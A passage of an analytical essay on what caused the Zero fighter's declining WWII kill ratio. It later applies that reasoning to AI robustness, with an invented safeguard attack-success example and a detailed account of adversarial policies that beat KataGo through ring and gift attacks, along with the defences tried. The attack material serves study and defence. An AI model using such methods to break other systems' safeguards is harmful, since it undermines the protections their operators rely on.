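At Guadalcanal, Marine Wildcat pilots adopted both the weave and hit-and-run attacks. The Japanese ace Saburo Sakai described how the weave worked against his commander, Tadashi Nakajima. Nakajima easily got behind a Wildcat, but before he could fire, its partner came at him from the side and he had to dive to escape.

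Pilots needed height to make diving attacks, and Wildcats climbed slowly, so early warning mattered as much at Guadalcanal as it had in China. Coastwatchers, Allied observers hidden on islands along the route from Rabaul, radioed when Japanese formations passed overhead. Radar on Guadalcanal then detected the formations as they came closer. At Darwin, radar and ground observers also supported the US 49th Fighter Group, according to *History Weekend*, a Chicago Boyz blog post on the campaign.

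Japanese pilots were learning too, though the Zero itself changed little. In September 1942, Tactical and Technical Trends (1942), a War Department periodical, warned that Zeros had "lately changed their tactics" against medium bombers. They now attacked in climbing turns from below and dived away on the far side. At the Battle of the Santa Cruz Islands in October, Zeros beat two Wildcats that were weaving, though another group of Zeros gave up after several passes at Flatley's weaving fighters. Stanley Vejtasa, a Navy ace, thought the weave was useless against experienced attackers. When he and Flatley tried it in mock combat, the attackers won every time. These results are hard to reconcile with O'Hare's, and the skill of the pilots playing the Zeros may account for much of the difference.

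### The captured Zero

On the day Thach fought at Midway, ground fire hit a Zero over Dutch Harbor in Alaska and cut an oil line. Its pilot, Petty Officer Tadayoshi Koga, tried to land on nearby Akutan Island. He touched down in a bog that looked like a grassy field, and the aircraft flipped over and killed him. A Navy patrol plane found the Zero five weeks later, nearly intact, and salvage crews shipped it to San Diego.

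In many popular accounts, this aircraft gave the Allies the secret of beating the Zero. The dates make that hard to believe.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 June 1941 | The Navy orders prototypes of the Hellcat, a new Grumman fighter |
| Before December 1941 | Thach and O'Hare try out the weave |
| 4 June 1942 | Thach uses the weave at Midway; Koga crashes on Akutan |
| 26 June 1942 | The first Hellcat prototype flies |
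| 10 July 1942 | An American crew finds Koga's aircraft |
| 30 July 1942 | A Hellcat prototype flies with a more powerful engine |
| 20 September to 15 October 1942 | Sanders makes 24 flights in the captured Zero |
| 4 November 1942 | The Navy issues its technical brief on the tests |
| December 1942 | The Army sends its own summary to fighter squadrons |

Americans were circulating information about the Zero before Sanders took off. Pinak's *US intelligence data on IJN Type 0 carrier fighter (A6M, Reisen, Zero)* reproduces an Army summary dated 4 September. A few days into the flights, the War Department also circulated Tactical and Technical Trends' *Notes on Japanese Air Tactics* (1942), which dealt largely with the Zero. Tactical and Technical Trends' *The New Mitsubishi-Nagoya Zero Fighter* (1942) reports what inspectors had learned from the wreck. It covers details from the guns to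 the radio valves and confirms that the aircraft had no armour, but it doesn't describe how the aircraft handled, because nobody had flown it.

Sanders added information about how the Zero handled. He described his flights decades later in an interview that appears in CAF Utah Wing's *Koga's Zero*. He said the first flight exposed the stiff ailerons, the slower roll to the right and the engine that cut out. The Navy radioed the fleet, advising pilots to push over into a vertical dive and then roll hard right at about 200 knots. The fleet replied that the maneuver worked.

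Kenneth Walsh, a Marine pilot, remembered using this escape on 1 April 1943, when a Zero got behind his Corsair. He dived until he had at least 240 knots and then rolled right, as the briefings had taught him. The Zero's tracers passed beneath him. He thought that without the briefings he would probably have rolled left, and the Zero would have stayed with him. This is one pilot's recollection, but the advantage of rolling right would have been very hard to discover without flying a Zero.

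The Army condensed the results into three rules, reprinted in *Never attempt to dog fight the Zero* (Ford, 2019). Pilots should never dogfight a Zero, never manoeuvre with one below 300 mph unless directly behind it, and never follow one in a slow climb. An American fighter that did so would stall at an angle where the Zero was still fully manoeuvrable, and the Zero could then loop over and come down behind it.

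Masatake Okumiya, a Japanese naval officer who was aboard Koga's carrier the day Koga's Zero was lost, wrote that the loss was "no less serious" than the defeat at Midway. William Leonard, a U.S. Navy ace who had fought Zeros and later flew this one, called the captured plane a treasure. He and Flatley persuaded the Navy to release it as a practice opponent, so that pilots about to leave for the Pacific could see a real Zero manoeuvre.

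Lundstrom notes that the pilots who fought at the Coral Sea, Midway and over Guadalcanal had tactics that worked without any test report. He quotes Frederick Trapnell, another Navy test pilot, who flew the captured Zero on 6 October 1942 and found that the plane, including its performance, was "exactly as originally created by intelligence". Leonard recalled that pilots in the early battles had learned on their own not to dogfight the Zero.

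Lundstrom is more convincing than Okumiya on the main point. Okumiya knew what Japan had lost but couldn't know how much American pilots had already worked out. Pilots were already using most of the advice that came from test flights of the captured Zero. The flights showed why that advice worked and at exactly what speeds, and they added the advice to roll to the right.

The claim about new fighters is even weaker. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command page that repeats the 12 to 1 ratio, information from Koga's captured Zero led to adjustments in the Corsair and the Hellcat. Minor adjustments are possible, but the Hellcat had flown before anyone found Koga's plane, and it had received a stronger engine before the captured Zero's first test flight.

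### What the tests got wrong

People also drew the wrong conclusions about the Zero's speed from the captured plane. In *Zero Model 21*, Dunn (2004) went back to the Navy's November brief to find out why published top speeds for this model range from 316 to 345 mph. Many later writers copied the San Diego figure of 326 mph at 16,000 feet.

The aircraft was capable of more than that. An engine's power depends heavily on the pressure of the air and fuel entering its cylinders. The Zero's emergency setting gave about 38 inches of mercury, but the testers measured its speeds at 35. They had used 38 only briefly because the engine ran rough and they were afraid of losing the aircraft. The automatic mixture control didn't work, so the pilot had to adjust the fuel mixture by hand. The wheel well covers and rebuilt canopy didn't fit flush, and the new matt paint added drag. Sanders remembered the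 repaired aircraft as "about 98 percent". That may be fair for the airframe, but it doesn't account for the testers measuring speeds below the engine's emergency setting.

Dunn then compared the tests with reports from combat. In the brief, the Navy rated the Wildcat and the Zero equal in speed close to sea level. But according to a report from Guadalcanal in late September 1942, the Zero was faster at every altitude, and a survey of forty fighter pilots there in October also found the Zero faster. This was despite Zeros over Guadalcanal almost always carrying an external fuel tank in combat, which slowed them down. Lieutenant Commander LeRoy Simpler, who had led a Wildcat squadron there, called the official comparison "flat wrong" when he heard it after coming home.

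The P-39 comparison has the same problem. A P-39 accelerated rapidly away from the Zero at 10,000 feet at San Diego, but over New Guinea, one P-39 pilot at about that height could barely outrun four Zeros in a slight dive at 350 mph.

Dunn concludes that the true maximum speed was probably 345 mph, the figure given by Sakai, which would make the test result about 6% too low. There is good evidence that the result was too low, since the testers themselves wrote that the aircraft had probably been somewhat faster in its original condition. The exact figure is less certain because it rests mainly on Sakai's memory and a 1944 American calculation that 345 mph was possible for a short time. Combat reports can't settle it, because pilots being chased by a Zero weren't measuring speed carefully.

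Tests of another captured plane understated the Zero's top speed. Mechanics in China had rebuilt it from a damaged aircraft, and its engine reached only about 2,050 rpm instead of the rated 2,500. American pilots reached 289 mph in it. A Wildcat pilot who took that for the Zero's top speed would have expected to outrun it easily.

The San Diego flights were a much more reliable guide to the Zero's weaknesses than to its maximum performance. Running the engine gently could not have made the ailerons stiffen at 250 knots, and Walsh's escape suggests that other Zeros had the same fault. A flight that reaches 326 mph shows only that the aircraft can go at least that fast. To find its limit, the testers would have had to push it as hard as a Japanese pilot would in an emergency, and risk losing the only one they had. AI evaluators have a similar difficulty with elicitation, the work of getting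 a system to show the most it can do.

The Navy's testers recorded these problems, but the Army's December summary gave a single set of speeds and left out the test conditions. A pilot who read only that summary could not have known that a Zero might be nearly 20 mph faster than the listed speed.

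## Separating opponents' learning from the other causes

By the start of 1943, American fighter squadrons had received written advice on how to fight the Zero, and American kill ratios then rose for the rest of the war. The advice can't be credited with the whole rise, because in the same years American pilots also got more and better aircraft and more help from radar, while the Japanese navy sent up pilots with less and less training. Tactics probably explain much of how the Wildcat held its own against the Zero in 1942, but far less of the lopsided American victories that began in late 1943.

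### How far the ratio moved

The US Navy report that Barber's team compiled in 1946 gives yearly American kill ratios, based on claims, below its *Note to Table 22*.

| Year | Carrier aircraft | Land-based aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1941-42 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 1943 | 8.8 | 4.7 |
| 1944 | 17.9 | 9.5 |
| 1945 | 20.8 | 25.5 |

The ratios count every type of Japanese aircraft, not only Zeros. Overclaiming was probably worse early in the war, so the real rise was steeper than the table shows.

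Some changes in the kill ratio happened too fast to have come from learning. American carrier aircraft claimed 10.9 Japanese aircraft per loss in March 1945 and 58.3 in April. The carriers were raiding Japan in March, but in April they were protecting the fleet off Okinawa, where most Japanese pilots were trying to get past the American fighters to reach the ships. The Navy's analysts attributed the monthly swings largely to how hard the Japanese resisted and which aircraft they flew.

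### The case for tactics

In 1942 the Americans had few other advantages. Their pilots weren't better trained, and the Wildcat climbed more slowly than the Zero. American aircraft did not outnumber Japanese aircraft in the field until late 1943, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), an official inquiry that collected Japanese records and questioned Japanese officers. Yet the few American units in the Pacific in 1942 were already inflicting greater losses than they suffered.

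Other Allied pilots did much worse that year against the same Zeros. In the two-sided counts, Wildcat pilots lost about one aircraft for each Zero they shot down, while Hurricane pilots lost nearly six. Poor warning and the confusion of a long retreat must explain part of that gap, but differences in tactics plausibly explain much of the rest.

The timing makes it harder to explain the later rise by tactics as well. Most of the useful advice had reached squadrons by the end of 1942. Land-based Wildcat pilots claimed 243 Japanese fighters and lost 79 aircraft in 1941-42, or 3.1 to 1. In 1943 they claimed 132 and lost 52, or 2.5 to 1, according to the *Notes to Tables 19, 20, 21*. The fall may not be real, because squadrons reported some losses late and the 1943 figure could include Wildcats that went down in 1942. But if better tactics were still spreading and nothing else mattered, the ratio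 should have improved, and there is no sign that it did.

### New aircraft

Better Allied aircraft arrived at about the time the Zero's kill ratio fell. During 1943 the Navy and Marines replaced most of their Wildcats with Hellcats and Corsairs, which had engines of about 2,000 horsepower compared with the Wildcat's 1,200. The US Army was also getting more P-38 Lightnings, which could fight at higher altitudes than the Zero. Hiroyuki Shindo writes in *Japanese air operations over New Guinea during the Second World War* that Japan never managed to build a reliable engine of 1,500 to 2,000 horsepower that was small enough for a fighter. Without one, adding armour and better fuel tanks made a Japanese fighter too slow.

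The Navy's figures let us compare the new fighters with the old one in the same year, 1943. The table counts only claims against Japanese fighters, of all types.

| American fighter, 1943 | Flying from | Fighters claimed | Own losses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildcat | land | 132 | 52 | 2.5 |
| Hellcat | land | 59 | 17 | 3.5 |
| Corsair | land | 526 | 94 | 5.6 |
| Hellcat | carriers | 148 | 18 | 8.2 |

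Land-based Corsair pilots did 2.2 times as well as land-based Wildcat pilots, and land-based Hellcat pilots did 1.4 times as well. Even these figures may overstate the new aircraft's advantage, since the Wildcats did more of their fighting early in the year, when Japanese pilots were better.

In the last row, Hellcats flying from carriers did 2.4 times as well as Hellcats flying from land. The Navy's analysts pointed to how commanders used them. Carriers could gather a large force, attack by surprise and leave, while the land-based squadrons fought under difficult conditions in the Solomon Islands. So choosing where and when to fight seems to have mattered at least as much as flying a Hellcat instead of a Wildcat.

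Japan's newer fighters give another way to estimate what the aircraft contributed. From September 1944 to August 1945, Hellcat pilots claimed just over 13 Zeros for each Hellcat they lost to a Zero, according to the *Notes to Table 28*. Against the three most advanced Japanese fighters, which the Allies called Frank, Jack and George, they claimed only 8.5 for each loss. Japanese pilots therefore did better in a better aircraft, but they still lost very badly. (Commanders may have given the new fighters to their best pilots, in which case the aircraft deserve even less of the credit.)

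### Fewer skilled pilots, and many more beginners

According to the Survey, the average Japanese navy pilot had 650 flying hours at the start of the war and just over 100 at the end, when the average American pilot had 600. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2016) gives training hours by year but cites no source. A Japanese navy trainee flew 700 hours in 1941, 500 in 1943, 275 in 1944 and 90 in 1945, while the US Navy's requirement rose from 305 hours to 525. The two sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing, but both show a fall of roughly the same size.

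By June 1944, American carrier pilots had far more training than their Japanese opponents. Before the Battle of the Philippine Sea, the Americans had two years of training and at least 300 flying hours, according to the Center for Naval Analyses' *Defense Against Kamikaze Attacks in World War II* (1970). Barrett Tillman writes in *1942* that most American naval aviators had 500 to 600 hours by then. The three Japanese carrier air groups averaged six, three and two months of training. One Japanese pilot, Y. Okuno, left university for flight training in December 1943 and had about 75 hours when he joined a squadron, according to WW2DB's *Interrogation Nav 56, Lieutenant (jg) Y. Okuno*.

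Japanese personnel records support only part of the usual account, in which Japan's veterans died at Midway and the navy never replaced them. Nippon Rikukaigun's *IJN pilots and planes*, a translation of tables from the official Japanese war history, lists 188 aircrew lost across the whole navy in June 1942, the month of the battle. That number is hard to reconcile with the Center for Naval Analyses' statement that very few of the experienced aircrew survived Midway. It is much more consistent with the Survey's finding that Japanese destroyers rescued two-thirds of the pilots from the sunken carriers. From August to November 1942, while the two sides fought over Guadalcanal, the navy lost 1,362 aircrew.

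Rear Admiral Seizo Katsumata, who had commanded several flying corps, gave American interrogators a similar account, recorded in the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Ferrying and Pilot Attrition, JNAF*. Before 1943, the navy planned on losing 20 to 30% of its flight personnel. It then raised the figure to 50%, which Katsumata attributed more to Guadalcanal and Rabaul than to Midway.

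The personnel tables also allow a rough estimate of how many veterans were left. Around the end of 1941 the navy had 1,760 pilots who had finished training at least two years earlier. Two years later, whoever remained from that group had at least four years' experience, and the navy had 1,271 such pilots:

1,271 ÷ 1,760 = 72%

For the 1,810 pilots who had less experience at the end of 1941, the same calculation gives 919 remaining, or 51%.

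The navy as a whole still had veterans at the end of 1943. It had nearly tripled its pilots, from 3,570 to 9,671, while the share with two years or less since training had risen from 50.5% to 77.5%. These totals include instructors, flying-boat crews and others who saw little fighting, so losses among fighter pilots were surely heavier than the totals suggest. The Survey reports that Japan lost all its fully trained navy air units in the Solomons and New Guinea, which can be true of the front-line units even though many experienced men were still alive elsewhere.

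Several Japanese decisions made the dilution worse. Mitsuo Fuchida, who had led the air attack on Pearl Harbor, blamed a "crack-man policy" that kept the best pilots on carriers when some should have been teaching. According to the Hoover Institution, planners had also expected a short war and had no substantial reserve of naval aviators. Then fuel ran short, largely because American submarines were sinking tankers. Late in 1943, according to Katsumata, the navy dropped the middle stage of pilot training to save fuel. New pilots had to finish their training in combat units, and many died while doing so.

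The decline in Japanese pilots' skill is hard to separate completely from American tactics. A Wildcat pilot who used the weave to shoot down a Japanese veteran in October 1942 also removed someone who might have led or taught younger pilots in 1944, so part of the later collapse was a delayed effect of what Americans learned early. But the fuel shortage would have hurt Japanese training even if American pilots had never used the weave.

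### Numbers, radar and fighter direction

The Battle of the Philippine Sea shows what numbers and radar could do together. On 19 June 1944 the Americans had almost 900 carrier aircraft, nearly 500 of them fighters, and the Japanese had 430. American radar picked up the first raid, of 69 aircraft, at 150 miles. The Japanese pilots then circled for 10 to 15 minutes about 60 miles from the fleet. This gave the Americans time for fighter direction, in which shipboard officers follow a raid on radar and guide pilots to it by radio. The Americans probably sent up well over 100 fighters. The Japanese lost 42 of the 69 aircraft, and none of the rest reached an American carrier.

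Of the 61 Zeros in that raid, 45 were carrying bombs. A pilot with a bomb, a few months of training and several American fighters above him was in a very different fight from the one Zero pilots had at the Coral Sea, but the Navy's tables count both planes simply as Zeros.

Radar alone can't have caused the fall in the Zero's kill ratio, because the Americans already had it in 1942. At the Battle of the Coral Sea, radar detected the Japanese attack 76 miles away, yet Wildcats and Zeros shot each other down in nearly equal numbers.

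The effect of numbers is harder to judge. In 1942, American carrier fighter pilots reported meeting 2.0 enemy aircraft for each American aircraft in the fight, and in 1945 they reported 1.2. Two squadrons could report the same enemy formation, so these figures probably exaggerate how many Japanese aircraft were present. But the odds in a typical fight improved by less than a factor of two, while the American kill ratio rose about sixfold. Greater numbers may have helped more outside the fight, by letting commanders rest tired pilots and choose their targets.

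### An old fighter with a better record than the new ones

The FM was an improved Wildcat that flew from small escort carriers. Between September 1944 and August 1945, FM pilots received credit for 87 Zeros and lost only two FMs to Zeros:

| American fighter | Zeros claimed | Losses to Zeros | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FM | 87 | 2 | 43.5 |
| Hellcat | 1,000 | 75 | 13.3 |
| Corsair | 327 | 27 | 12.1 |

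Aircraft quality alone can't explain this order of kill ratios. A Wildcat has more than three times the Hellcat's ratio, even though the Navy had replaced the Wildcat on its large carriers because it wanted something better.

The Navy's analysts warned against reading the figures that way, because the FM's escort carriers did not usually meet "the same heavy resistance" as the fast carriers operating ahead of the fleet. A few Hellcats also flew from escort carriers, and over the whole war their pilots claimed 51 Japanese fighters for two losses, or 25.5 to 1. The ratio was 17.5 to 1 for the FM and 14.3 to 1 for Hellcats on the large carriers. The Hellcat therefore still looks better than the FM in the same job, as the analysts concluded.

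Two losses is also a very small number. If the FM's real level of risk would have produced seven losses on average, there would still be about a 3% chance of two or fewer, and 87 to 7 is only 12 to 1, much the same as the Corsair's ratio. The losses may also be slightly undercounted. The analysts divided the Hellcats and Corsairs lost to unidentified aircraft among the Japanese types, but did not do this for the one FM that an unidentified aircraft shot down.

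Even so, the Wildcat's kill ratio had risen sharply since 1942. Dividing the 87 claims by 2.5, the overclaiming factor assumed earlier for 1942, still gives the FM a ratio of about 17 to 1, whereas the older F4F had been roughly even with the Zero. The FM was a better aircraft than the F4F, but the Zero had improved too. Tactics can't explain much of the difference either, because many Wildcat pilots at Guadalcanal had already used the weave and diving attacks. The remaining explanations are weaker Japanese pilots, lighter resistance, greater numbers, better fighter direction and better American training. We can't separate their effects using the FM's record.

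### Spitfires over Darwin

The Zero kept winning over Darwin in 1943, even after Allied pilots elsewhere had learned how to fight it. Three Spitfire squadrons in the Royal Australian Air Force's No. 1 Fighter Wing defended Darwin, mainly against the Japanese navy's 202nd Air Group. Peter Ingman, who has written a book on the campaign, notes that many of the group's pilots had started the war with more than 1,000 flying hours.

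The forum thread *Spitfire mk VB/Seafire vs Zero* sets each side's claims beside the other side's recorded losses. These are five of the raids, not the whole campaign:

| Raid, 1943 | Spitfire pilots' claims | Japanese losses | Japanese claims | Spitfires lost to enemy aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March | 9 | 1 Zero | 8 | 4 |
| 28 June | 6 | 1 bomber crashed on landing | not known | 2 crash-landed |
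| 30 June | 7 | 1 bomber crash-landed | 16 | 5 |
| 6 July | 9 | 2 bombers, 2 more crash-landed | 14 | 6 |
| 7 September | 5 | 1 Zero | 13 | 3 |

Excluding crash landings, the Japanese lost 4 aircraft and the Spitfire wing lost 18, a ratio of 4.5 to 1 in favour of the Japanese. If every crash landing counts as a loss, the totals are 8 Japanese aircraft and 20 Spitfires, or 2.5 to 1. Only two of the Japanese losses were Zeros, but bomber gunners may have shot down some of the Spitfires. The wing lost four more Spitfires to engine failure on 30 June and 6 July.

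The Spitfire pilots claimed 36 aircraft in these raids, at least four times the number the Japanese lost. Some people have suggested that the missing losses belonged to other Japanese units, but a poster in another thread, *Tactics*, replies that no other navy fighters appear in the logs of either the 202nd or the bomber unit it escorted. According to *Darwin Spitfires*, History of War's review of Anthony Cooper's book on the campaign, the wing claimed about 60 victories in all, but the true figure was lower. Kristen Alexander, writing for the Australian War Memorial, reports that later research found only one Japanese fighter lost on 15 March, yet a photograph caption in the same article still says that at least 14 Japanese aircraft were shot down that day.

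Tactics from Europe contributed to the Spitfires' losses. Clive Caldwell, who led the wing, believed in the "Big Wing", in which all three squadrons form up before they attack. This took so long that the Spitfires were low on fuel when they reached the bombers, which had often already dropped their bombs. According to Peter Dunn's *Japanese Air Raids at Darwin, NT on 2 May 1943*, the wing sent up 32 Spitfires that day and lost 15, five of them because they ran out of fuel.

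But the wing had many other problems. Many of the pilots hadn't been in combat for a year or more, and some of the most experienced had gone to other units. The whole wing shared one radio frequency, which became useless in a large fight. On 15 March Squadron Leader Raymond Thorold-Smith led the attack without enough height and before the rest of the wing was in position. Alexander thinks Thorold-Smith was probably short of oxygen, because he had taken off with nearly empty bottles.

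In August 1943 two Australian pilots flew a Spitfire against a captured later-model Zero and judged the Zero superior at all heights up to 20,000 feet, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Spitfire vs Zero*. The Spitfire accelerated so slowly that a Zero behind it could keep firing while the Spitfire tried to dive away. At 26,000 feet, however, the Spitfire was 20 knots faster. The raiders usually came in above 25,000 feet, so a Spitfire pilot who dived on them from above and kept going had a reasonable chance.

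We therefore can't use Darwin to work out how many Spitfires were lost because of the European tactics. It does count against two simple explanations of the Zero's decline. The defenders had ground controllers and fought on roughly equal terms, so early warning was not enough. Many of them also tried to dogfight the Zero despite having heard about its tight turn before they arrived, so knowing about it was not enough either. Ingman judges that neither side won decisively, which is very different from what happened to Zeros elsewhere later that year.

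### What fits 1942, and what fits the rout

For the even fighting of 1942, tactics are the best single explanation, together with early warning and good teamwork. The new fighters had not arrived and the Americans did not outnumber the Japanese. Japanese pilot quality was only starting to slip. In December 1942, Tactical and Technical Trends reported that the Japanese were saving their best men by sending less experienced pilots on routine missions with one first-line pilot to lead them. By then the Wildcats had been holding their own for months. (Since Wildcats and Zeros were nearly even in their first big battle, learning here explains why the Zero never got far ahead. It doesn't explain a fall.)

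The later rout needs the other causes. Carrier Wildcats claimed 2.6 Japanese fighters per loss in 1942, and Hellcats claimed 13.3 Zeros per loss to Zeros in the last year of the war, about five times as many. The land-based figures for 1943 suggest that a new aircraft multiplied the ratio by between 1.4 and 2.2. Dividing that out leaves a factor of between 2.3 and 3.6 for everything else:

5.1 ÷ 2.2 = 2.3

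5.1 ÷ 1.4 = 3.6

If pilots overclaimed more in 1942 than later, the remainder is larger still. The decline in Japanese pilot quality probably accounts for most of it. The timing and the FM's record both support this, and Shindo argues that even outdated Japanese aircraft remained very effective with a good pilot until the end of the war. The Center for Naval Analyses lists five causes, including industrial capacity and the stagnation of Japanese technology, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Shindo thinks no single cause was decisive.

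### A procedure for splitting a fall

The same reasoning works for any measured advantage that has fallen, including an AI system's.

1. Count the early and late results in the same way. If the grading rule changed, regrade both sets with one rule before looking for causes.
2. List everything else that changed, with dates, and cross out any cause that arrived after the fall. The Hellcat can't explain 1942.
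3. Find cases where one thing changed and the rest stayed nearly the same. Historians have to take what they can find, such as Hellcats on land and at sea. Someone with a stored copy of an AI model can rerun the old attacks on it and then the new ones.
4. Look for cases where the supposed cause was present and the fall didn't happen, as at Darwin.
5. Where two causes work together, measure each one with and without the other.
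6. Leave whatever remains as unexplained. Don't credit it to the opponents' learning by default.

The fifth step needs an example, with invented numbers. A safeguard's attack success rate is 5% at release and 45% a year later. Attackers have found new methods, but the tester has also gone from one try per request to ten. Running all four combinations on the same model gives:

| | One try | Ten tries |
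|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | 5% | 15% |
| New attacks | 20% | 45% |

The new attacks add 15 percentage points if the attacker gets one try and 30 points with ten. The extra tries add 10 points with the old attacks and 25 with the new. Neither cause has a single correct share of the 40-point rise, because each makes the other more effective. If a report needs one number for each cause, the average of its two figures is a fair choice, which gives 22.5 points for the new attacks and 17.5 for the extra tries.

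## Capability results: game-playing AI after opponents studied it

Games are the closest AI parallel to air combat, because each contest ends in a win or a loss and opponents can study the system between contests. Researchers can also test old and new opponents against a stored copy of the program, which avoids most of the difficulties of interpreting the Zero's record.

In the best-documented cases, a fixed system kept beating nearly everyone but lost badly to a few opponents who knew a particular weakness, so its average score hardly changed. The Zero's kill ratio was also an average, but by 1943 a large share of the pilots it met had received the same advice on how to fight it.

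### Beating KataGo by playing badly

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches ahead. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of future positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, the 2022 version was much stronger than the best human players.

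Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each program, called an adversary, played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. An untrained adversary would have lost every game to the full-strength version and learned little, so they started it against older, weaker versions and moved it up to stronger ones as it improved.

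The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass when the scoring rules put the adversary ahead. It won 99.9% of its games this way, and training it took only 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained a second adversary against the repaired version, and this one found a weakness that was much harder to fix. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99%. Often it collapses only one move before the capture. More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

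| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move even on high-end home hardware.

Amateurs can beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo would easily beat the amateurs. A rating that places every player on one scale of strength can't represent this cycle, so no one could have predicted it from KataGo's very high rating.

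People could also learn the adversary's method. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players used the method against several other strong Go programs. The adversary did poorly against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It chose moves by predicting KataGo's replies, whereas a person who understood the method could probably adjust it to a new opponent.

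How fast KataGo's advantage fell depends on whether one counts calendar time or attacker effort. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness, although Wu had noticed earlier that other Go networks misjudged rings. Training the second adversary then took 2,223 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day), about 14% of what KataGo's training had used. Three years of ordinary play was therefore weak evidence of how KataGo would do against someone trying to break it.

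### Attempts to repair it

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that contained a ring. With this training, the May 2023 network, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the old adversary, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website.

Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary another 1,155 GPU-days of training against repaired networks. The retrained adversary won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring. The repair had roughly halved the win rate and made each further gain require more training, but someone who reran only the old adversary, as a static test does, would have concluded that the repair had almost eliminated the problem.

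In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly by training new adversaries against each one. The table adds the two earlier networks for comparison. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the study.

| Network attacked | Defence | KataGo's visits | Best ring attack's win rate |
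|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | practice from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | more of the same | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | more of the same | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Research version | nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Research version | different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

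These rows show that ring attacks kept working, but we can't tell from them whether KataGo was becoming safer or weaker over time, because the attackers' training also varied.

The first defence, KataGo's own, was practice from prepared positions. Besides new ring attacks, Tseng and colleagues found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then can't recapture because Go forbids repeating an earlier board position. This adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more. Training the adversary took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

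For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The final network lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries, but the ninth adversary still won 42% when KataGo searched at 65,536 visits. They also trained a separate adversary without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, which an outside attacker would not have. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore gave substantial protection against an outside attacker when KataGo searched deeply, which is easy to miss in the paper's conclusion that none of the defences withstood new adversaries.

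The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of network. In the online discussion *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggested that the network evaluates a group by passing information about nearby empty points from stone to stone. This shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of cases but could fail on a ring, which practice games rarely contain. Convolutional networks like KataGo's might be especially prone to this error because they build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at the level of top humans but still lost 78% of games to a retrained adversary. That leaves self-play as the most likely cause, since a program that practises only against itself seldom meets positions that neither side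 would create.

A human player would find the rings in these attacks much alike and about equally easy to defend against, but each variation was partly a new problem for the networks. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. Training a defender against a known attack therefore took relatively little computing power, but it gave little protection against other attacks.

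### KataGo in 2026

The newest KataGo network in these tests is from May 2024. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes training to fix blind spots as continuing through 2025. According to the same page, Go networks in general are still weaker in positions with very large groups or races to capture. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a thesis from December 2025, uses KataGo's defeat as a leading example of the problem. Given this history, a new adversary would probably beat the current network at some level of search, but how much training it would need is unknown.

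KataGo is still far stronger than people at ordinary Go. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat it two games to one, but with a two-stone head start. That head start was worth about 17 points, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game. Shin lost the first game badly. In the second, Shin chose an opening that used up space early, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and won by 4.5 points. For the third, Shin planned to avoid fights and hold solid territory, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), and won by 11.5 points.

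Shin clearly learned during the match, but three games are too few to show how much the learning mattered. The contrast with Pelrine is more informative. Shin, the best player in the world, needed two extra stones to beat KataGo by playing good Go, while Pelrine had beaten an older version after giving it nine. The versions and time limits differed, but hardly enough to explain an eleven-stone gap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, which is true only of official matches, since Pelrine and others had beaten it years before.

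### Is Go unusual?

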